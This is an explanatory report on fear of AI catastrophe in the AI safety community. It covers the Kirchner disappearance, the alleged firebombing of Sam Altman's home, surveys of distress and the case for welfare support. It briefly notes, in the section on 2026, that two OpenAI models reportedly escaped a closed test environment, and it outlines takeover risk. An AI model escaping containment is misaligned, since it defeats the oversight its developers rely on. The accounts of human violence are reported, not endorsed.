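# Preventing desperate and harmful acts by people who fear a near AI catastrophe: the case for welfare support in the AI safety community

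## Fear of a near AI catastrophe and the acts linked to it

Some people who build, study or campaign about artificial intelligence (AI) believe that within years it may kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Either outcome would be an AI catastrophe. Most of them respond by writing papers, lobbying legislators, running experiments on AI models or protesting. A very few have allegedly threatened or attacked others, and friends of at least one have feared that he would harm himself.

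People disagree about how to prevent more such acts. Some propose welfare support, which means therapy, crisis help, time off, practical help and conversations with trained colleagues for people whose fear or exhaustion has become a burden. Others would rely on moral argument and strict rules against violence. Some critics blame the warnings of extinction and want campaigners to change the message, and some would leave the problem to police and company security staff. Each proposal depends on an idea of what went wrong in a small number of real cases, and people often argue from those cases without agreeing on what happened.

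### The belief and the people who hold it

The fear rests on a short argument. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intend. If it pursued other goals and could out-plan the people trying to correct it, they might not get a second chance. The argument doesn't assume that the AI would be malicious or conscious. Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded the protest group Stop AI, told a reporter for UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) that these systems could become powerful enough, "even without consciousness, to control the world". He first had this thought in college, and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 made it concrete for him.

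Estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and puts the chance at 10% to 20%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave his conclusion in the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Other experts consider the scenario little more than a fantasy. The AI safety community consists of people who organise their work or campaigning around the risk: researchers, policy staff, campaigners, funders and the members of a few online forums. The community is loose, and a research lead at an AI company may have little in common with a protester outside its door except an estimate of the odds.

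How fear of an AI catastrophe affects people's conduct depends heavily on when they expect it to happen. Someone who expects it in 2060 can wait for legislation, train a successor, have children and accept some defeats, while someone who expects it in 2028 may feel that every slow method has already failed. The size of the stakes adds to the pressure. On the community's forums, people sometimes reason that their own work has perhaps one chance in ten thousand of making the difference, and that even at those odds, a future so large justifies a good deal of unhappiness now. This reasoning doesn't imply that they should hurt anyone, but it can make rest seem selfish. Telling them to do something enjoyable doesn't address it.

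### Why the fear sharpened in 2026

Staff had been leaving AI companies over safety for three years before the wider public paid much attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, compared the audiences that their warnings reached. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, drew 6.1 million views in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma warned that the world was "in peril" when he left the safeguards team at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in February 2026, and his warning drew about a million views. In July 2026, an open letter urged the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at the leading companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. By then, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed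 test environment.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence, in a post that passed 100 million views within days, about sixteen times Leike's total. Colleagues who remained at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's description "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty.

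Coxon's argument was not new, so Lichtenberg looks to the audience to explain why it spread. Opinion on data centres had turned hostile in February and March, and by September 77% of respondents in one national poll were worried about their electricity rates. People already angry at the industry were ready to believe worse about it. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process in which repetition makes a belief seem plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the reach of Coxon's argument is not evidence for or against the risk. But many more people have now encountered the claim, most of them alone on a phone, with no colleagues to discuss it with.

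By then, the warnings came from current staff as well as people who were leaving. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, also echoed Coxon's account, Lichtenberg reports. Current staff at several companies had signed the July letter.

This makes it harder for friends to reassure a worried person. In 2023 they could say, with some truth, that most of the people closest to the technology were calm. By the autumn of 2026 they could no longer honestly say so, and any help people offer has to work without that reassurance.

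However, Coxon's resignation cannot explain the two cases that dominate the debate. Sam Kirchner of Stop AI disappeared ten months before Coxon resigned, and the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came five months before. Some people were already afraid enough to act in these ways well before the fear was widespread.

### Drastic acts and harmful acts

People who expect a catastrophe soon have responded in many unusual ways. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, has said that he doesn't put money into a retirement plan because he does not expect the world to be around. Hinton, Leike, Sharma and Coxon left their jobs. A July Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026), described young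 people in the San Francisco Bay Area leaving careers for think tanks, nonprofits and street protest groups. In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and two other men did the same outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Police arrested members of Stop AI for blocking the doors of an OpenAI office in February 2025. The most extreme acts alleged are threats, assault and arson.

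These acts, which range from forgoing a pension to arson, don't fit on a single scale because they vary in both how drastic and how harmful they are. An act is drastic if it breaks sharply with how the person would otherwise live and requires a large sacrifice from them. It is harmful if it risks serious injury to them or to somebody else. Resigning from a well-paid job is drastic but harms no one. A threat may require almost no sacrifice from the person who makes it and still leave hundreds of office workers afraid to go home. Legality is separate from both properties, since a blockade breaks the law but usually injures nobody, while a hunger strike is lawful but can kill the person who undertakes it.

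For the purposes of prevention, a desperate act is one that risks serious harm to oneself or others and that a person commits because time or other options seem to have run out. A long hunger strike might qualify, depending on how far the striker intends to go and what medical care is available, but giving up on a pension does not.

Drastic acts are a poor warning sign of violence, since a Nobel laureate and much of the safety staff of the leading laboratories have also taken them. They are also misleading in the case of Reichstadter, who used drastic protest before he took up AI. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In early December 2025 he went to jail again, for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop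 AI has since said that it removed both of its founders, Reichstadter and Kirchner, in 2025 over "provocative statements regarding violence", but only Kirchner is alleged to have committed an assault.

### Sam Kirchner, November 2025

Kirchner, who was 27 when he disappeared, had moved to San Francisco from Seattle. He met Reichstadter through PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI development. PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law, and the two men wanted civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 and modelled it on older traditions of non-violent obstruction through sit-ins, locked doors and deliberate arrest.

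Kirchner said many times that he was committed to non-violence, and friends say they believed him. They also say he could be hot-headed and dogmatic, and was visibly suffering because of his beliefs. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. One older member of the circle, who had fallen into a deep depression years earlier while protesting against nuclear weapons, sometimes urged him to tone it down and take a breath. Wynd Kaufmyn, a core organiser, said afterwards that Kirchner had "the weight of the world on his shoulders".

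On 28 October 2025 the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. Hall and others wanted a more hopeful message than the gloomy one Kirchner favoured, and Hall later thought this had left Kirchner feeling "betrayed and scared". The campaign was doing better than ever. On 3 November its legal team served Altman with a subpoena on a theatre stage, and members were preparing for a trial over their arrests, hoping to turn it into a public referendum on AI, according to Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, a digest of reporting by the news site SFGATE.

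On Sunday 16 November, Kirchner argued with the others at a planning meeting over the wording of material for a demonstration, and grew so upset that the meeting fell apart. He left, saying that he would go ahead with his own idea alone. That evening, Hall says, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he worried about what Kirchner might spend it on, and Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion.

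Hall says that by Monday morning Kirchner was apologetic but torn. He was exasperated by the movement's slowness. Hall recalls him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members of Stop AI called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what he might do, but nothing came of the call.

For the next few days the group dealt with the matter privately. It expelled Kirchner and kept him away from its funds. He accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Members were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. They did not think he posed an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or a way to get one.

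Shortly before four on Friday morning, Kirchner posted online that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He had also missed a court hearing over the February blockade. When members of the group went to his flat in West Oakland that morning, they found it unlocked and empty. His bicycle was gone, but his laptop and phone were still there. The members called the police again and warned the major AI companies that he was missing and might be dangerous.

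Shortly before eleven that morning, police took a call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices, and the company told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, the internal alert described an activist who had expressed interest in physically harming employees and might have tried to acquire weapons. Goldman writes that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Stop AI, which publicly named Kirchner the next day, said it knew of no specific threat.

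These accounts are hard to reconcile. Perhaps members mentioned a worry about what might happen, and it came to be described as a threat as it passed from caller to dispatcher to company security. Or one of the callers may have known something that the group did not. It matters whether the man announced a massacre or had a breakdown, hit a friend and fled.

In its public statement, Stop AI told Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not yet done anything he could not come back from. Some readers thought this message was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people had been afraid of being attacked at work, and one insisted that he must never return to AI campaigning. An adviser to the group wrote that they felt responsible for not realizing he might go so far.

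Hall spent two and a half weeks searching the hills and alleys of the Bay Area for Kirchner. He feared that Kirchner's anguish over AI would drive him to violence, and he was equally afraid that Kirchner would come to harm. No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, five months after he vanished.

### Daniel Moreno-Gama, April 2026

Unlike Kirchner, who was at the centre of his group, Daniel Moreno-Gama, the 20-year-old whom prosecutors accuse of attacking Altman's home, had little involvement in any group. He lived in Spring, a suburb of Houston, attended community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria. His lawyer says he had no criminal history.

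About two years before the attack, he joined PauseAI's open server on Discord, a chat platform. PauseAI says that he posted 34 messages there, none containing an explicit call to violence, and had no other involvement. On 3 December 2025 he wrote that midnight was close and that it was time "to actually act". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports that moderators flagged the message as ambiguous and that one of them warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. Between January and March 2026 he published six long essays online, at least one of them about human extinction through AI.

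He also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says that it answered with a firm yes and that he never posted again. It says only that the exchange took place several months before the attack. Separately, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" online with the hosts of a podcast about AI, Duffy reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI*. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurer.

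According to his lawyer, deputy public defender Diamond Ward, his mental health was declining over the same months. Ward told the court that the defendant had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, and had received more than one diagnosis. His parents said in a statement that his difficulties were recent and that he had never harmed anyone.

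Prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman, attacked the house with an incendiary device early on 10 April, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt. Investigators say he was carrying a document about the danger of AI to humanity, with the names and addresses of people who appeared to be executives, directors and investors of AI companies.

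California charged him with eight offences, including the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with* (2026). Federal prosecutors added charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, with maximum terms of 20 and 10 years, and the US Attorney promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism. Ward called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused the authorities of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to please a billionaire, according to Rodriguez's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that she would have acted the same for any San Franciscan.

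PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds PauseAI, all condemned the attack within days. Some people online called it justified, and one compared the attacker to Mangione and called both men heroes. Altman wrote within hours that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked for calmer rhetoric, according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

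On 5 May Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and the judge granted a defence request for a mental health evaluation (Associated Press, 2026). Later that month the same judge, Kenneth Wine, refused to release him before trial. At that hearing, described in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home will remain*, Ward said Moreno-Gama had the support of his family, including his mother, who had moved to be near him, and of churches in Texas and California. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, answered that any support he had before April had not stopped him, and that he had planned for weeks. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be "seriously mentally ill" but held that public safety came first.

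In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had telephoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on his behalf two days before the attack, and they thought she might be an accomplice (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). She may have had nothing to do with it. If she was involved, much of the commentary describing him as an isolated young man will need to be revised.

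At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which lets a Californian judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant undergoes treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported that the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being. Ward said that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set the preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, for 19 August. Going into late summer, the defendant had pleaded not guilty and was still in custody, and no court had made a finding on his state of mind. Both sides may turn out to be partly right, because a person can be psychotic and still plan an attack for weeks.

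### Violence with other roots

Alongside these two, commentators often mention the Zizians, a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota. US authorities have linked people in or near the group to six deaths between 2022 and January 2025. A landlord in a rent dispute with tenants survived an attack in which a member of the group died, and was later killed in a second attack. The parents of one associate died in their home in Pennsylvania. A US border agent and another associate died in a shootout in Vermont after a traffic stop. The group's connection with AI risk is indirect. LaSota came to the Bay Area wanting to work on the problem, recruited among people who cared about it, and then fell out bitterly with the organisations that worked on it. None of the victims outside the group worked on AI, and no public evidence suggests that anyone killed them to prevent a catastrophe.

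The prosecutions have moved slowly, and by the end of 2025 no jury had given a verdict on any of the killings. Federal prosecutors were then seeking the death penalty against one defendant over the border agent's death, another was awaiting trial in California for the landlord's murder, and LaSota faced trespass and weapons charges in Maryland. The group is weak evidence about fear of AI and better evidence of what can happen inside a small, isolated circle with a dominant personality.

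Violence over data centres is a different matter. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "no data centers". A data centre project in his district had recently won approval. The Wall Street Journal cited this shooting, along with the Altman case, as an example of people who believe that they must stop an AI apocalypse by any means necessary. The note does not support that. Opposition to data centres is mostly about electricity bills, land and who gets to decide. It has become a majority position in American polls, and people can hold it without having any view on superintelligence. The gunman was still unidentified in July, so the note is almost the only evidence of motive.

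People have also reportedly vandalized and attacked driverless taxis and delivery robots. Duffy writes that some people see these machines as early signs of a high-tech future that not everyone wants. Some of the people responsible may hate automation, and others may have been drunk or bored. Unless their motives are known, these incidents are not evidence for or against any theory about fear of extinction.

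Sorting the events this way matters when judging remedies. Neither a counselling service for AI safety researchers nor a forum moderator would have reached whoever shot at Gibson's house. Anyone who treats all these events as a single rising trend of anti-AI violence will judge each remedy by whether it could stop the whole trend, which none could.

Two publicly known cases remain in which someone who feared an AI catastrophe allegedly turned to violence or threats of it. One involves an alleged assault on a fellow campaigner and a disputed threat against company staff. The other involves an alleged arson and attempted murder in which nobody was injured. By comparison, 1,100 employees signed the July letter, PauseAI has volunteers in chapters in several countries, and far more people have read the warnings and carried on with their work. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such acts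 happen or to profile the people likely to commit them. The public record may also leave out private crises, because a suicidal crisis that a friend talks someone through does not make the news the way a fire at a famous man's house does.

### Who noticed what, and when

The people around Kirchner had seen the strain for months. They heard him renounce non-violence within a day of the alleged assault and called the police the same day. But they had no clear next step in the four days between that call and the discovery of his empty flat. Hall and Kaufmyn describe arguments, an apology, an expulsion and a search, but mention no clinician or crisis team. The expulsion was hard to avoid after an alleged beating, but it cut him off from the work that had organised his life and from the people best placed to see how he was doing, in the week when he was most at risk. The police might have found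 him if they had taken the first call more seriously, as might a friend assigned to stay with him.

In Moreno-Gama's case, several people who did not know each other each had part of the information. A moderator saw an ambiguous message in December. Someone at Stop AI answered a question from him about violence, and podcast hosts had an exchange with him about killing executives. His parents saw that his health was failing, and he was seeing a psychiatrist from February. Specialists in preventing attacks call such hints leakage, meaning that a person tells or signals to others beforehand what they intend to do. Each hint on its own was the kind of remark that moderators often see and that almost never leads to an attack. The forums' rules worked as intended in that he stopped talking about violence there, but the moderators also lost sight of him.

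Welfare support within the AI safety community was more likely to have made a difference in Kirchner's case than in Moreno-Gama's. Kirchner was a known member of a small group and was obviously distressed. The people around him cared about him but had no training or service to call on. Moreno-Gama had a family, a church and, on his lawyer's account, a psychiatrist for about two months before the attack. His contact with the community amounted to 34 messages and a question. A support scheme for its members would probably never have reached him, unless the moderator who sent the warning in December had also been able to refer him for help.

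## The case for supporting people in distress

Kirchner's friends in Stop AI could see that he was in trouble, and they had nobody to call but the police. Advocates of welfare support want people in that position to have someone else to call, and they want help to reach the person in trouble months earlier. No single author has made the whole case. The forum posts, interviews and podcasts that argue for parts of it contain five premises between them:

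1. Distress about AI catastrophe is common among people who work on it or follow it closely.
2. Distress and isolation narrow the options a person can see, until a desperate act may look like the only one left.
3. Friends, housemates and colleagues notice that somebody is in trouble before the police or a clinician does.
4. Support is cheap next to the harm it might avert.
5. The community owes support to people in distress whether or not it averts any harm.

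Someone who accepts that the community owes this support has reason enough to provide it without the other arguments on the list. The claims about narrowed options and early notice matter to people who favor support as a way to prevent violence or suicide, and either could be false.

### Who argues for it, and why

The argument that distress can lead to violence comes from *Death and Desperation*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI catastrophe for many years. The post warns that "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky's phrase for how to keep working on the problem while expecting to fail, might be making vulnerable readers desperate. It argues that people make bad decisions when they feel threatened and see no options. Most people also accept that violence is justified at some point, so a frightened person can justify it without changing their moral principles if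 they believe that point has come. The community urges its members to "do something" about the risk, which usually leads them into research. Once they think their families are in danger, the same advice can become "a war cry", and an attack that will probably achieve nothing can look like the only hope. The post is most concerned about people who are lonely, anxious or depressed, feel they have little to lose, and dream of becoming humanity's saviour.

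The author had no remedy to offer. Early readers voted the post down to −3. One reader who upvoted it wanted to direct "the more volatile" towards productive work. "Community support" came up only in the comments, from someone who wasn't sure what it would look like.

After the attack on Altman's home, better-known people began to talk about prevention. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He didn't think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but said that preventing radicalization "needs to be an active, ongoing effort", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, expects job losses and other grievances to drive more people to desperation, and thinks keeping things peaceful will take more work over time. The work they describe could be forum moderation or moral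 argument as easily as therapy.

Most people who propose actual services argue instead that exhausted people do worse work. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for therapy or resilience sessions within fellowships, regular support inside organisations, and free services for everyone in the field. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety researchers came through it.) The post justifies the expense by the "resilience of the talent we're building". Another writer on the forum had an AI model estimate how much of the field's output is lost to poor mental health, and the result was 6% to 7%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 13%. The writer had only skimmed the calculation, so the estimate deserves little weight. The writer added that it is also bad in itself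 for colleagues to be distraught.

A support programme meant to raise output would start with salaried researchers, who are easy to reach through their employers, while one meant to prevent violence would start with the lonely and disaffected people described in *Death and Desperation*, many of whom have no employer in the field.

### How common the distress is

The best available figures come from a 2026 survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of Clearer Thinking, a website of psychological tools. He presented the results in June on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling global problems. The number of people who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the episode, puts the sample at about 80. Respondents were mostly aged 25 to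 45, with less than ten years in their field. They worked on animal welfare and building the effective altruism community as well as on AI and other extinction risks.

The survey gave them a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced in their work.

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% |
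| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

The median respondent ticked six challenges. Of all respondents, 52% said that such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. The typical respondent was under strain but functioning, and very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder, the two clinical conditions Greenberg discussed.

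Giving respondents a list of difficulties probably raised the numbers, because ticking a box takes less effort than raising a problem unprompted. When respondents described their difficulties in their own words, about 9% mentioned fear of death and about 13% mentioned loneliness or trouble with relationships. "Burnout" also covered a wide range of problems, from lost motivation to being too stressed to function.

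Respondents selected themselves, which may have skewed the results in either direction. People who find the work painful had more reason to answer, but the most exhausted may have ignored the survey, and those who had already quit were probably never asked. With only 80 respondents, the burnout figure has a margin of error of about eleven percentage points. Greenberg didn't separate the AI respondents from the animal welfare ones, so the survey gives no rate for distress about AI in particular. It supports a modest version of the first premise, that strain is widespread among people who do this kind of work but severe illness is not.

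*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post by someone who has watched colleagues struggle, attributes most burnout in the field to a lack of hope rather than overwork. It advises people to stop doing work that they rationally conclude is too unlikely to help. But in Greenberg's sample, 59% reported burnout and 29% reported hopelessness or depression. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of those with burnout did not report hopelessness or depression. The most common complaint was being unable to stop working, though despair may still account for the worst cases.

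Journalists have since reported strain among people who work on the newest models. Lee Won-ji's *Are we making a monster?* (2026), in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, summarises a Financial Times story of 22 September 2026 headlined "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society". Several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most advanced models, had reportedly taken leave or received professional counselling for psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter linked the strain to intense testing before each release and to how fast the technology was spreading and improving. Lee describes a growing psychological burden on researchers who develop the models as well as on those who test them. Nine days earlier, Jacob Coxon had told the BBC that staff still at Anthropic were frightened too, according to The News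 International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

Four sources and one former employee are too few to establish a rate, and Coxon was campaigning for a slowdown at the time. The account of the Institute includes people who stopped work, whom Greenberg's percentages don't cover. But it mixes the effects of fear with those of a punishing test schedule, which would exhaust even staff who had no fear of extinction.

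### People at the edge of the community

Greenberg surveyed people who work in these fields, so the survey would have missed Moreno-Gama. It would also miss the student whom every fellowship has rejected, the volunteer who hands out leaflets at weekends, and the reader who has followed the arguments for years without speaking to anyone who agrees with them. Greenberg reported no findings on suicidal thoughts or attitudes to violence, so the survey can't show how often either accompanies strain, even among respondents.

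One result suggests that people at the edge may be worse off than the respondents, even though they have no deadlines and can step away from the problem. Some respondents said that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the questionnaire had no option to say that the work had improved their mental health. Rodriguez concluded that, for some people, being able to act was a relief. Greenberg compared this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients schedule worthwhile or pleasant activities before they feel like doing them. If useful work relieves dread, people who feel dread but have no useful work go without that relief.

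A reader made the same point in a comment on *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist's LessWrong post. The reader described distress among people who know about the concerns but are in no position to help. Another reader, new to the community, had found it much less supportive than other technical fields. This newcomer felt free to leave, but suspected that the coldness would do more harm to someone who did not feel free to leave.

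These are remarks by individuals, and there is currently the least evidence about the people who matter most to the argument that support helps prevent violence.

### Would any insecure job do the same?

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared Greenberg's results with studies of early-career academics that the commenter had found using an AI model. In the journal Nature's 2019 survey of 6,320 doctoral students, 78% ranked work-life balance among their top five concerns. Among 302 Australian doctoral students, 42% had frequent imposter thoughts. In another Nature survey, 51% of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, while 45% of Greenberg's sample had considered leaving or cutting back.

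The commenter concluded that much of the strain in AI safety might come from long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. People in the field have a motive for overlooking this, because it is more flattering to attribute their distress to worry about humanity's future than to a three-month contract. If the causes are ordinary, the field can borrow from what universities have already tried instead of inventing a special kind of care.

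Another participant replied that the comparison strengthens the case for dedicated support. Academia is notorious for low pay, too many doctorates and no job security, while AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are distressed at similar rates without those pressures, something else must be causing it, and the subject matter is the obvious candidate. Universities have also known about their mental health crisis for decades without solving it, so they may have few proven remedies to offer.

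Bene, another contributor to the discussion, disputed the claim that jobs in AI safety are secure. There appears to be no census of the workforce, but one 2025 estimate put it at about 1,100 full-time posts in organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. A 2026 projection put the number of research fellowship places that year at 2,000 to 2,500, many of them lasting only a few months, whereas postdoctoral posts tend to last for years. MATS, a prominent research training programme, has recently accepted between 4% and 7% of applicants. Of 18 MATS fellows it tracked for five months after their funded extensions, about 17% were unemployed and a third were doing independent research. Bene did not deny that fear of catastrophe contributes, or that tailored support could be useful.

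The figures can't settle the dispute, partly because they measure different things, such as whether people rank work-life balance among their top five concerns and whether they are unable to switch off. The most comparable figures, on depression and anxiety, are evidence against a special burden. A meta-analysis covering more than 15,000 doctoral students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% and of anxiety in 17%, whereas Greenberg found very few likely cases of either disorder. His respondents may have less depression and anxiety than the average doctoral student, but his sample is tiny and the screening methods may differ. It would be more useful to survey permanent staff and people on short fellowships with the same questions, including when they expect an AI catastrophe.

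How much the dispute matters depends on why one wants support. An exhausted researcher needs help whatever the cause, although longer contracts might do more good than counselling. The argument that support prevents violence depends more on the cause. It requires people to be distressed about the end of the world, because nobody has suggested that career setbacks such as a rejected fellowship application lead people to see an attack as humanity's last hope. Any part of the 59% that ordinary job insecurity explains therefore doesn't support that argument.

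### What therapists describe

Before recording with Greenberg, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists whose patients mostly work on risks of human extinction. They described a common sequence. It often begins with excitement, because the person has learned something important that few others know and has found a purpose and friends. Later, the person enters what Rodriguez called a "chronic, low-grade emergency state". They check the news compulsively and can't slow down, since stopping feels like ignoring a fire. After longer in the field, many alternate between frantic work and collapse, and some become hopeless.

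Greenberg explained why repeatedly checking for danger doesn't calm people. A friend of his is terrified of flying but flies regularly. He studies the forecast before every trip and cancels if the weather looks doubtful. He learns only that flying is safe for people who watch the weather constantly, so he stays afraid. Someone who reads each announcement of a new AI model may be doing much the same. Reading about AI all evening doesn't reduce its danger, though Rodriguez pointed out that this danger may be real in a way that the danger of flying mostly isn't.

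The therapists also described patients who were isolated both outside and inside the community. Relatives and old friends may think that the patient is an alarmist or has joined a cult. Within the community, a disagreement over whether it is right to work at an AI company can turn into an accusation of helping to cause the catastrophe, and some patients no longer feel at ease with close friends after such disputes. A person can therefore have nobody to talk to, even among people who share the fear.

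In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, Ivanov, the psychotherapist whose post drew the comments above, uses altered cases to illustrate several problems that a general therapist might not expect. Alex, an engineer at a company trying to slow ageing, decides that AI will soon either cure ageing or kill everyone, quits his job, and wonders why he should floss. Dmitry, a student, works harder than he ever has, doesn't recognise his burnout, and then becomes depressed because he can't work. Bella's therapist treats her fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious and leaves her feeling that not even a therapist understands her.

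Greenberg warns against the mistake that Bella's therapist made. In cognitive behavioural therapy, which treats distress partly by changing habits of thought, therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for and against a fear. This helps someone who thinks an unanswered text means a friend has stopped liking them, but it does little for someone who has spent years weighing the evidence on AI and concluded that the outlook is bad. A coach who works with people in the field, and so has a professional interest in the matter, adds that explaining the technical background can use up most of a session.

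Greenberg's alternatives do not try to change the belief. One comes from the psychologist David Burns, who asks patients to imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel. Patients often resist therapy because they suspect the therapist wants to turn the dial to zero. When Greenberg asked Rodriguez where she would set it, she chose a level well below her current one but above zero. Another alternative is acceptance, which Greenberg explains with the example of a patient who will probably die within a year but might survive. The patient can accept that death is likely and still take every treatment that might help. Greenberg recommends that people talking to sceptical relatives describe their feelings and leave out the forecast, because a mother who thinks the forecast is absurd may still want to comfort her frightened son.

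This advice doesn't rely on reassurance that friends can no longer honestly give. But these clinical accounts don't show that distress leads to desperate acts. The patients in them quit jobs, lie awake and quarrel with friends, and unlike the isolated reader in *Death and Desperation*, they had a therapist. Rodriguez does report Greenberg's view that constant vigilance harms judgement, which experiments on stress can test more directly than clinical anecdotes.

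### Who notices first

The claim that friends notice first has had little explicit defence, perhaps because it seems obvious. Kirchner's case fits it well.

However, life in the community can make distress harder to notice. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people can share an office, a house and a social life with others who all work on AI risk. A housemate who also reads about new models at two in the morning may not find it odd when someone else does. One organiser who spent the summer of 2026 in such a setting plans to interview the parents, partners and old friends of people in the field, partly because they remember what the person was like before. These relatives, partners and friends may be the first to see a change, but they are unlikely to know which colleague to contact about it.

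Strain is easier to recognise than danger. Greenberg's respondents advised newcomers to act on early signs such as poor sleep, waking up stressed or losing motivation. If 59% of a workforce of 1,100 has experienced burnout, that is about 650 people, and probably none of them will ever attack anyone. Signs this common are a good reason to offer someone help, but they are a very poor basis for suspicion. If a support scheme treated them as evidence of danger, people would learn to hide their symptoms.

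### What it would cost, and what the community owes

*Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* estimates that everything it proposes would cost about $300,000, but a serious programme would cost several times as much. Divided among 1,100 full-time staff, $300,000 is roughly $270 each, which would pay for one or two sessions with a private therapist in San Francisco and leave nothing for fellows or volunteers.

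Support could still be worth the money because of its effect on productivity. If each of those 1,100 people costs $100,000 a year to employ, the total is $110 million. Support costing $3 million, ten times the proposed sum, would pay for itself if it raised their output by about 3%, less than half the loss in the AI model's rough estimate for the field. However, a good share of that loss may come from causes that therapy can't address.

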